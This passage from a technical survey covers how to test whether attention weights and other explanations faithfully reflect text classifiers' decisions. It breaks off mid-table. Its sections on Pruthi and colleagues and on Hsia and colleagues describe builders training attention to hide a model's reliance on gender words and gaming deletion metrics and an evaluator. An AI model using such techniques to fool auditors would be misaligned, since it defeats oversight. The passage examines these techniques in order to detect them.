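On five datasets, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations was 7 to 16 percentage points lower for classifiers with the extra training than for ordinary ones. Confusion probably accounts for some of the difference, but the extra training also produces a different model, and raw comprehensiveness can be lower just because a model relies on more words.

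*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extends the idea to every masking rate, in a method called masked fine-tuning. Half of each mini-batch (the examples processed in one training step) stays unchanged. For each example in the other half, the procedure draws a rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of its tokens at random. Pretraining for BERT-like models includes the mask token, but usually on only 12 or 15% of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning can erase what the models learned about it. Training took roughly twice as many epochs, but the models kept their accuracy on unmasked text.

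The researchers first checked the result by masking every token, which leaves only the length of the text. A classifier that handles masked text properly should then do at least as well as one that always answers with the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers did worse, which is clear evidence that they mishandle masked text. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

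Partly masked text has no such reference level, so they used a statistical test. It records the distribution of values inside the network on randomly masked validation texts and checks whether a new masked text produces unusual values. They ran it separately for each explanation method, because the explanation determines which tokens are masked, whereas training masked them at random. With masked fine-tuning, the test consistently found nothing unusual, except on a few datasets at full masking. Such a test can miss problems, so this result does not prove that there are none.

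The deletion test then follows the recursive procedure without the retraining. It masks 10% of the tokens, recomputes the explanation on the masked text and repeats. These are the relative areas for RoBERTa on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task.

| Explanation | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 40.4% | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3% | 98.3% |
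| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9% | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | 136.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | 136.0% |
| Beam search | 187.3% | 139.2% |

Beam search looks directly for the masking order that lowers performance most. Scores can exceed 100% because a signed explanation makes it possible to mask only the supporting tokens, and the opposing tokens that remain can push accuracy below its level on fully masked text.

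Methods that mask tokens to compute their scores, such as leave-one-out and beam search, generally scored best. Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes these methods more faithful, since the model has now been trained on masked inputs like the ones they use. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they had no valid way to measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning. The table also shows that much of the advantage comes from the signs of the scores. Among unsigned scores, leave-one-out leads by less than ten points on SST-2 and has no lead on bAbI-2. Beam search also optimises the quantity that the test measures, so its first place is weak evidence that it would rank first on a different test.

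Masked fine-tuning still seems the best starting point for a builder who controls the training, because it tests the classifier that users will get and can test a single prediction. But it may also train the classifier to guess from fragments, because the masked copies keep their original labels. For example, if "not bad, enjoyable" is labeled positive, so is "[mask] bad, enjoyable". The fine-tuned classifier could therefore depend less on "not" than the original did.

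The method needs a model with a mask token, so it suits encoders. Guide Labs has since applied the idea to pretraining. Its Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, is trained to restore masked tokens at masking rates from 0% to 100%. It therefore learns to treat a masked position as "no information here" before any fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs expect interpretability constraints to work better during pretraining than during fine-tuning, because they can shape the model's representations while those are still forming.

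### Deleting part of a token

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* proposes soft deletion, which needs no retraining. It sets random elements of each token's embedding to zero instead of removing whole tokens, and the token's score determines the probability. For a token with a score of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each element to zero with probability 0.8, while soft sufficiency keeps each element with probability 0.8. The test therefore uses the size of every score and needs no cutoff between rationale and remainder.

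The evidence for soft deletion comes from Chan and colleagues' check, which measures how often a metric rates a real explanation above random scores. Averaged over four datasets and five explanation methods, soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, against 39.4% for the usual version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Soft deletion does better here, but none of these figures is high. Chan and colleagues had found much higher ones with other datasets and explanation methods, so the check's results depend heavily on the set-up. The check also doesn't show that half-erased embeddings are similar to the classifier's training inputs. Soft deletion resembles dropout, a common training technique that randomly zeroes values, but dropout doesn't concentrate on the tokens that matter most.

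Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in the soft scores. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and may do well for that reason alone. Their correction, from January 2026, raises every score s_i to a common power α, chosen so that the average over the m tokens equals a target π:

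(1 / m) × Σ s_i^α = π

Two explanations with the same π keep the same expected number of words.

Suppose one layer scores three tokens 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, the squares of the first layer's scores. Both layers rank the tokens identically, but their average scores are 0.50 and about 0.30, so the uncorrected test keeps more of the text for the first layer. With a target average of 0.5, the correction leaves the first layer's scores unchanged and takes the square root of the second's, which makes the two sets of scores identical.

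This matters especially for attention weights, which add up to 1 and so average 0.05 in a text of 20 tokens. If a tester uses them directly as probabilities, soft comprehensiveness erases only about 5% of the text. Almost any method with scores spread between 0 and 1 will erase more, and so will seem to find more important words. Huang and Chan recommend running the test at many values of π and plotting the results. A method with high sufficiency at a small π has found a small set of words that is enough to produce the output.

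The correction makes explanation methods comparable but does not make the deletion test more valid, because the damaged embeddings are the same kind of input as before. Scores of exactly zero stay at zero under any positive power, so a layer that gives most tokens a zero can never reach a high π. Huang and Chan tested the method on Llama and Mistral, which generate text token by token, so its behaviour on encoder classifiers is uncertain.

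### Planting evidence with a known answer

A tester can avoid deletion by building data in which the right explanation is known, as Zhou and colleagues did with the articles in beer reviews. Bastings and colleagues keep most of the data real. They add new tokens to the vocabulary and insert them into copies of real examples, where these tokens alone determine the label. The copies increase the size of the dataset by 20%, and the classifier has to learn both the ordinary task and the rule for the new tokens.

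The researchers used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, so "#0 … #1" means one class and "#1 … #0" the other. The two-token rules imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which no single word is decisive. For these rules, the researchers also scattered single planted tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the classifier could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

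Two checks confirm that the classifier uses the rule. The classifier should score close to 100% on a test set where every label follows the planted tokens, and here it scored at least 99.7%. A classifier trained without the rule should score at chance level on the same texts, and here it scored exactly 50%. Each explanation method is then scored on precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two tokens it ranks highest. The ranges below cover three datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments.

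| Explanation | BiLSTM, one token | BiLSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

"By length" means that a token's score is the length of its gradient vector. This method was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the BiLSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Averaging the elements of the gradient vector instead lowered BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. The way a gradient vector is converted to a score can therefore matter more than which method is used, and a layer that outperforms "gradients" may have outperformed only a poor version of them.

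Each figure comes from a single training run. The larger limitation is that the planted rule is simple and never fails, whereas real evidence is spread out and often contradictory. A layer that misses the planted tokens has a clear fault, but finding them only shows that the layer can expose a simple shortcut. This is useful for debugging but doesn't guarantee that the layer will explain an ordinary review faithfully.

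Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, build the known answer from whole sentences, without changing the training data. They join two or four texts in random order, half from the class being tested and half from other classes, using only texts that the classifier labels correctly. In such a mosaic, evidence for the class should lie in its own texts and evidence against it in the others. The score is the share of total attribution, by absolute value, that has the correct sign for the text it falls in, after adjusting for the length of each text. Random attributions score about 0.5.

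The score passed a basic check, with integrated gradients averaging 0.91 for a trained classifier and 0.51 for one with random weights. On three datasets, integrated gradients scored between 0.83 and 0.94 and LIME between 0.85 and 0.90, while four other gradient-based methods stayed near 0.5. One of those four, the averaged gradient, had also done badly on planted tokens. Integrated gradients did better here than in the BERT columns above, perhaps because finding the right sentence is easier than finding the right word.

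Mosaics have their own weaknesses. A positive review can contain real criticism, so some evidence for the negative class may lie in the positive part of the mosaic. The classifier was also trained on single texts, so a mosaic is another unfamiliar input. Mariotti and colleagues found that the ranking of tokens within a sentence hardly changed with the sentence's position in the mosaic, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

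The score is also unsuitable for plain attention weights, which have no sign and don't depend on the class being examined. Suppose the weights average 0.06 per token in the positive half of a mosaic and 0.04 in the negative half. The score is then 0.6 for the positive class and 0.4 for the negative class, and the two average 0.5 whatever the weights are. The test works properly for a layer with signed contributions for each class.

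### How a builder can inflate the scores

Unfamiliar inputs also make deletion scores easy to manipulate. Hsia and colleagues put a second model in front of a finished classifier and trained it to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the rationale or lacked the rationale. For complete texts, the system returned the original prediction. It gave the predicted class a probability of 1 when it detected a rationale alone, and 0 when it detected a text without its rationale.

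On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although no explanation had improved and the classifier's performance on complete reviews had not changed. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the unmodified classifier.

The added model was trained on exactly the altered texts that the test uses, so this system meets Guide Labs' validity condition if the condition is read literally. The condition should also require that the classifier be trained to predict the true label from what remains of an altered text, just as it is for complete texts. Masked fine-tuning happens to meet this requirement.

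Even that doesn't prevent all manipulation. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, judges a rationale with a separate model trained to predict true labels from randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch rationales that merely encode the prediction, as when a selector picks a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues defeated it using nothing about the classifier except its prediction. They highlighted the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With ten such words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass.

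A builder can cause similar problems unintentionally. If the training objective rewards comprehensiveness, the model can lower its loss either by giving higher scores to the words it uses or by learning to change its answer whenever highlighted words are missing. Freezing the classifier while a separate layer learns the scores prevents the second, but this is impossible with pooling attention because its weights help to compute the output.

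Freezing the classifier also lets the layer learn to select odd subsets of words on which the classifier happens to be confident. Hase and colleagues found such subsets easily by random search. For an ordinary BERT classifier on sentence pairs, they drew up to about 1,000 random subsets of tokens per text and kept the best. On average, these best subsets gave the predicted class a probability 1.5 points higher than the full text did, which counts as perfect sufficiency or better. For a classifier trained on masked text, the best random subsets gave a probability 15.4 points lower than the full text did. Training a layer for sufficiency on an ordinary classifier does the same search more efficiently.

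An implausibly high average comprehensiveness can be a sign that the deletion test is invalid. With two equally common classes, a classifier should predict a probability of about 0.5 once all the evidence is removed. If the original probability was 0.95, comprehensiveness would be 0.45. Some reviews will score higher because their remaining words support the other class, but for the average to reach 0.89, the remaining words would have to support the other class strongly in nearly every review.

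A layer trained on a deletion measure should also be tested in a way that was not part of its training. Planted tokens are a good choice because the correct answer doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to missing words. If the layer's comprehensiveness has risen but it finds the planted tokens no more often than before, the classifier has probably learned to react to missing words.

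## How to test whether existing attention weights explain a decision

A tester can run deletion tests on attention weights, as on any other scores. Because the weights help compute the prediction, the tester can also check them more directly by changing them, keeping the rest of the classifier fixed and seeing whether the output changes. The best-known tests date from 2019, and most use a BiLSTM with a pooling layer, as in the earlier example "not a waste of time".

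### Comparing the weights with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace first tested the attention weights without changing them. For each text, they ranked the tokens by attention weight, by the size of the gradient and by leave-one-out, and computed Kendall's τ between the rankings. τ is 1 if two rankings order every pair of tokens the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The ranges below give the average for each of the two classes.

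| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
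| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.4 means that the attention weights and the gradients order 70% of token pairs the same way, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. They agree far more closely when the model uses the simple encoder, which does not mix tokens. The attention layer works the same way in both models, so the BiLSTM's mixing of tokens probably causes the weaker agreement.

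A low τ does not prove that the weights are wrong, since gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should equally lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. They concede that attention could still agree well on the top few tokens. If the interface highlights only three words, the tester should compare the top three words from each method.

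### Changing the weights in a finished classifier

In the permutation test, the tester keeps the encoder's vectors fixed, shuffles the attention weights among the positions 100 times and records the median change in the output. In the running example, swapping the weights of "waste" and "of" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.79 to 0.55, so the weights matter there. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, shuffling often barely changed the output, even when one token had a large weight. For one negative film review with "waste" highlighted, the median change was 0.006. Shuffling changed the output most clearly for hospital notes that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes, where a few words probably determine the label.

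Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69, its maximum, when no token has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In the review above, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the probability of "positive" stayed at 0.01.

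Whether such a search can succeed depends on the values w · h_i, because the classifier's score is their weighted average. In the running example, this value is 2.0 for "waste" and at most 0.5 for every other word, so any weights that keep the probability within 0.01 of 0.79 must leave about half of the total weight on "waste". But if the encoder had copied the evidence to every position, so that each value was 1.33, all possible weights would give the same output. When shuffling the weights has no effect, the positions are roughly interchangeable for that text, and a heat map that singles out one of them is misleading.

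A large change is harder to interpret because the output layer never received shuffled weights during training. The test therefore fails the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs set for interventions.

### Why a second set of weights does not refute the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the adversarial search. A binary classifier reduces each text to a single score, and the average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. The alternative weights only have to add up to 1 and give the same score. These are two equations in 179 unknowns, so other solutions are unsurprising. The search also treats each text separately. No trained attention layer produced the alternative weights, and perhaps none could produce them for all texts at once.

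Their more basic objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "wooden", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. If the layer puts its weight on "dull", the heat map correctly shows which vector supplied most of the sum. Weights concentrated on "wooden" would give the same prediction, but this refutes only the claim that the prediction required "dull", not the first map. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, though they think a model should then highlight both words.

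The objection is convincing for redundant evidence, but it doesn't explain the move from "waste" to "was". The word "was" doesn't suggest a bad film, so its vector can support the prediction only if the encoder has added information from other words. The vector at "waste" may be just as mixed, so the original attention map is also in doubt. Adversarial weights are therefore weak evidence against an attention layer but fairly good evidence that the encoder mixes words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support.

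### Tests that require retraining

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to retrain the classifier with all attention weights fixed at the same value. If it performs just as well, the learned weights add nothing to its performance that needs explaining.

To make the adversarial test fairer, they trained a whole second model to imitate the first model's outputs with different weights. For each text, it minimises

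(difference between the two outputs) − λ × KL(new weights ‖ old weights)

where KL is a measure of how far the new weights are from the old ones and λ sets how much that distance counts. One set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for every text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the average divergence of the adversary's weights from the original ones.

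| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights | F1, adversary | Adversary's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

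Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets because attention hardly helped on them. On the other four, their adversarial model closely matched the original F1 with quite different attention weights, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. But for a given change in output, it could not move the weights as far as Jain and Wallace had by searching separately for each example.

As a baseline for such divergences, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. On SST, the weights stayed similar across seeds. For diabetes notes without the diagnosis, they varied so much that the adversarial differences look less remarkable. When weights vary this way, a heat map describes one training run and not the task. It can still be faithful to its model, since two models can rely on different words.

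Their last test moves the attention weights to a simpler model. They trained a small network that processes each word separately and forced it to average the words using weights it had not learned itself.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
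| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights do tend to fall on informative words. It mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights, but these came from a more extreme adversary than the one in the previous table. On the diabetes notes, the more extreme adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690.

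This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A word can be informative about the label without being the word that the BiLSTM used. The model also computes the weights after processing the whole text, so their pattern may itself reveal the class. A BiLSTM's weights can also miss informative words completely, as they did in the beer reviews where only the articles predicted the label.

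### Removing attended items until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set a lower standard by ignoring the encoder and testing only whether the weights show which vectors matter to later layers. They set the chosen weights to zero, rescale the others to add up to 1 again, and recompute the output. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

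The tests used three sets of reviews (one each for products, businesses and films) and one set of questions sorted by topic, each with five or ten classes. The results below are for models whose final attention layer weights sentences. Each model ran on each text once without the sentence that had the highest attention weight and once without another sentence chosen at random.

| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence does | Neither does |
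|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 87.7% |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight has more effect than removing a random one, but it usually leaves the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith therefore continued down the ranking until the decision flipped, which takes fewer removals when the ranking is better. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. Attention often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of these 16 models, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts.

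The encoder made a large difference here too. In models with a recurrent encoder over the whole text and attention over individual words, the decision often didn't change until a large share of several hundred tokens had been removed. It flipped after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

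Even a good ranking can take many removals to flip a decision. In the running example, removing "waste" and rescaling the other weights lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.59. No further removal can bring it below 0.5, because none of the five vectors supports the negative class. Serrano and Smith leave out texts whose decision never changes, but weak opposing evidence can still delay a flip in the remaining texts. Comparing rankings is more informative than counting removals, because both rankings are tested on the same classifier and text.

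Researchers still use this procedure. *CVTA* (2026), a paper on forecasting irregular time series, removes the three most attended variables and, separately, the three least attended ones, then computes a confidence interval for the change in error on the same predictions. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. The paired interval is worth copying, but comparing the most and least attended variables is an easy test to pass. Serrano and Smith's models would probably have passed it, even though gradients ranked the same vectors better than the attention weights did.

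### Weights trained to hide a word

All these tests assume that the builder trained the weights only to classify well. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, show what happens if the builder wants to conceal something. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

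The penalty is zero when the forbidden words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender helped to predict the answer. The forbidden words were gender indicators such as "she" and "Mr". In another task, each film-review sentence was paired with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word in the film-review sentence was forbidden.

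| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words, normal | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 0.08% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 0.01% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 60.6% | 77.7% | 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 59.0% | under 0.01% |

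All the models except the BiLSTM on sentiment kept their accuracy while their attention weights on the forbidden words fell almost to zero. They must still have used those words, because models trained without them did worse. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the sentiment BiLSTM was too small to stay accurate while keeping its attention off the forbidden words.

They also showed heat maps from the occupation BiLSTMs to three graduate students. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with normal attention and 0% with the penalty. They rated the highlights almost as trustworthy with the penalty, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Weights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because they were mostly concentrated on a single uninformative word.

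The models still used the words, despite giving them tiny attention weights, in at least two ways. On a task where pronouns alone determined the label, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly after the researchers had set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, so it must have moved the information to neighbouring positions. A model without an encoder can't move information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which had a large effect even when multiplied by a tiny weight.

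The experiment shows that a classifier can use a word even when it gives that word little attention, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces deceptive weights. Auditors who don't control the training therefore can't rely on attention. To check for gender bias, they could instead swap "he" and "she" throughout the text and see whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't require access to the weights, and the altered text remains fairly ordinary.

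### Which weights to read in a transformer

A transformer classifier usually predicts from the final vector of a special token, [CLS], so the obvious heat map shows the attention weights from [CLS] to the other tokens. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) takes these weights from the second-to-last layer, drops the special tokens, sums the weights of the word pieces in each word and averages over the heads.

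Dropping the special tokens can discard most of the attention. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention goes to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a segment. Tokens that attract attention in this way are called attention sinks. The gradients for attention to [SEP] are very small from the fifth layer on, so changing the weight slightly hardly changes the output. Heads probably attend to [SEP] because softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, even when the head has nothing to add. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the pattern. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that some heads attended more to negation words or nouns after fine-tuning, but those weights were negligible compared with the weights on [CLS] and [SEP].

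Dropping [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights can produce a convincing heat map from a head that has almost no effect. Suppose a head gives [SEP] 0.95, "not" 0.04 and "bad" 0.01. After rescaling, "not" has 0.80 and looks decisive. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) recommends multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. This reveals when a token with a large weight has a vector close to zero, and it would also reveal the long pronoun vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model.

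A single layer's row also ignores the mixing in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. In each layer, they average the heads' attention tables into one table W and mix it equally with the identity matrix I, because a transformer adds each position's old vector to the new one:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

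Attention rollout averages each layer's table of attention weights with the identity matrix, then multiplies the tables from the last layer down to the first. For example, in a two-layer model, the position of "bad" might give "not" a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. "Not" gives itself 0.8 in the first layer, and "bad" gives itself 0.8 in the second. After averaging, the weights from "bad" to "not" become 0.3 and 0.1, and both self-weights become 0.9. Rollout gives "not" a total share of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 in the final vector at "bad", compared with a raw weight of 0.2 in the last layer. A variant called attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each input token.

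Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with the effect of replacing each token with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, so rollout and flow barely improved on the best single layer. On a fine-tuned DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

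Rollout is likely to give poor results on ordinary classifiers. It uses only the attention tables, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, which do much of the model's computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it gives the same map whichever class the model predicts. Sinks also appear in rollout maps. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows maps for six language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, in which a few unimportant tokens take most of the share and different sentences produce similar maps. In deletion tests on text classifiers, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) often finds rollout no better than raw attention.

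In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as an explanation in transformers and argue that the formal arguments against it are mistaken. They isolate the part of each attention matrix that affects the output and report that it plays a causal role in tasks that depend on context. This supports using the filtered weights as an explanation, but not the raw weights that most interfaces show as a heat map.

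### Intervening on attention in a transformer

The transformer version of Serrano and Smith's test is attention knockout. The tester picks a token and sets the attention scores that point to it to minus infinity before the softmax, so no position can attend to it in that layer. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses three schedules to locate where a language model depends on one position, and they suit a classifier equally well. The tester blocks one layer at a time, then layers 1 to k, then layer k to the last. If blocking "not" changes the prediction only in the early layers, the model has moved the word's content to other positions by the later layers, and a heat map from the last layer can't show this. Hase and colleagues identified blocking a token in every layer as one of two milder ways to remove it.

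Sinks make knockout harder to interpret. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image transformers that look identical in the attention table. Some have a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing. Others have a value vector of normal length and pass the same information to every position. Setting the value vector of the first kind to zero changed little, but blocking attention to it was disruptive, presumably because the softmax moved the weight to tokens with real content. A tester who only zeroes weights and rescales could therefore wrongly conclude that [SEP] carries vital evidence. Setting the token's value vector to zero and leaving the weights unchanged is safer, because it removes the token's contribution without increasing the weight on other tokens.

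The tester can also replace a layer's learned weights with uniform ones, which applies Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline to a trained model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this one layer at a time in a 12-layer model for tables of data. The share of variance that the model explained fell from 0.81 to 0.03 when the first layer was changed, to 0.19 for the second and to 0.55 for the third, but stayed at 0.64 or higher for each of the others. In such a model, a late layer's weights would be unlikely to explain a decision well. A text classifier may behave differently, but checking takes only one run per layer for each text.

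A test can also switch off whole heads. Kadem and Zheng review experiments that did this to BERT's heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Replacing a head's output with its average over the dataset is less likely to create unfamiliar values than replacing it with zero. With either replacement, two heads that do the same job can both seem unimportant when tested one at a time, just as redundant words can.

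Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of removing it. In four small language models, they added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head. They first confirmed that attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24%. If this attention helped the models retain context, performance should have improved. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no significant benefit, the larger Llama model seemed to get worse, and gains and losses in the fourth model cancelled out. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries did help, which suggests that a token's effect depends on what its vector contains rather than how much attention it receives.

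Checking that attention moved clearly improves on earlier work, but the result is less decisive than it sounds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift only for tokens five positions away, but their finding of no benefit also covers much longer distances. The finding for the larger Llama model rests on two runs. Dangal and Shakya also looked for better performance, while a test of an explanation should look for any change in the output. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) ran that kind of test on the weights a language model places on its own earlier layers. Removing one source did about five times as much damage as removing another, although it had less than half the weight.

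### An order for the tests

Tests that need no retraining are a sensible starting point for a pooling layer already in use. The list omits adversarial weights because they mostly reveal interchangeable positions, which shuffling finds with less computation.

1. Shuffle the weights, or make them uniform, and recompute the output. If it barely changes, the weights did not drive this decision and the heat map should not be shown as its explanation.
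2. Set the top weights to zero, rescale the rest and compare the effect with removing random positions and those that gradients rank highest. If the other rankings flip the decision sooner, attention misranks even the vectors that it weighs.
3. Delete or mask the highlighted words in the input, with a classifier trained to handle gaps. If the weights passed the previous test but fail this one, they describe the vectors correctly and the encoder has mixed the words. The builder then needs a different encoder or a way of retraining it that keeps each vector closer to its word.
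4. Swap any word that the classifier should not be using, such as "he" for "she". If the prediction changes although the word has almost no weight, the weights are unsafe for audits.
5. Retrain with uniform weights and with several random seeds. If uniform weights do equally well, the layer can go. If the weights differ widely between seeds, a heat map says something about one trained model but little about the task.

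For a transformer, the tester should check the length of the value vectors before the first step, so that attention sinks don't dominate the map, and use zeroed value vectors in the second step. A failure applies only to the layer and heads that supplied the map. But trying others until one passes selects for a good score, so the tester should test the final choice on a fresh set of texts.

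## How to train attention weights to match the model's decisions

If attention weights fail these tests, builders can still keep a soft weight for every token and change the encoder, the formula for the weights or the training objective. Changing the encoder suits cases where it mixes information from several words into each token's vector. If the weights misrank even the vectors' importance to the decision, it is better to change the weights directly.

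### Keeping each vector close to its word

In an ordinary BiLSTM, evidence spreads to nearly every position. *Staying True to Your Word* measures this by running each position's vector through the output layer alone, as if that position had all the attention. For correctly classified articles in AG News, positions gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89, although many words in an article have little to do with its topic. The attention layer can therefore put its weight almost anywhere without changing the prediction.

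Tutek and Šnajder tried four ways of keeping h_t, the encoder's vector at position t, closer to e_t, the embedding of the word at that position. Two of them change the architecture, by attaching e_t to the end of h_t (concatenation) or adding it to h_t (a residual connection). The other two change the training. Tying adds a penalty to the classification loss:

penalty = δ × (1/T) × Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

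where T is the number of tokens and δ sets the strength. The masked-word objective hides 15% of the tokens and trains the encoder to predict them as well as the class, much as in BERT's pretraining.

The researchers then shuffled the attention weights in the finished classifiers. The table shows how many points of F1 each one lost.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
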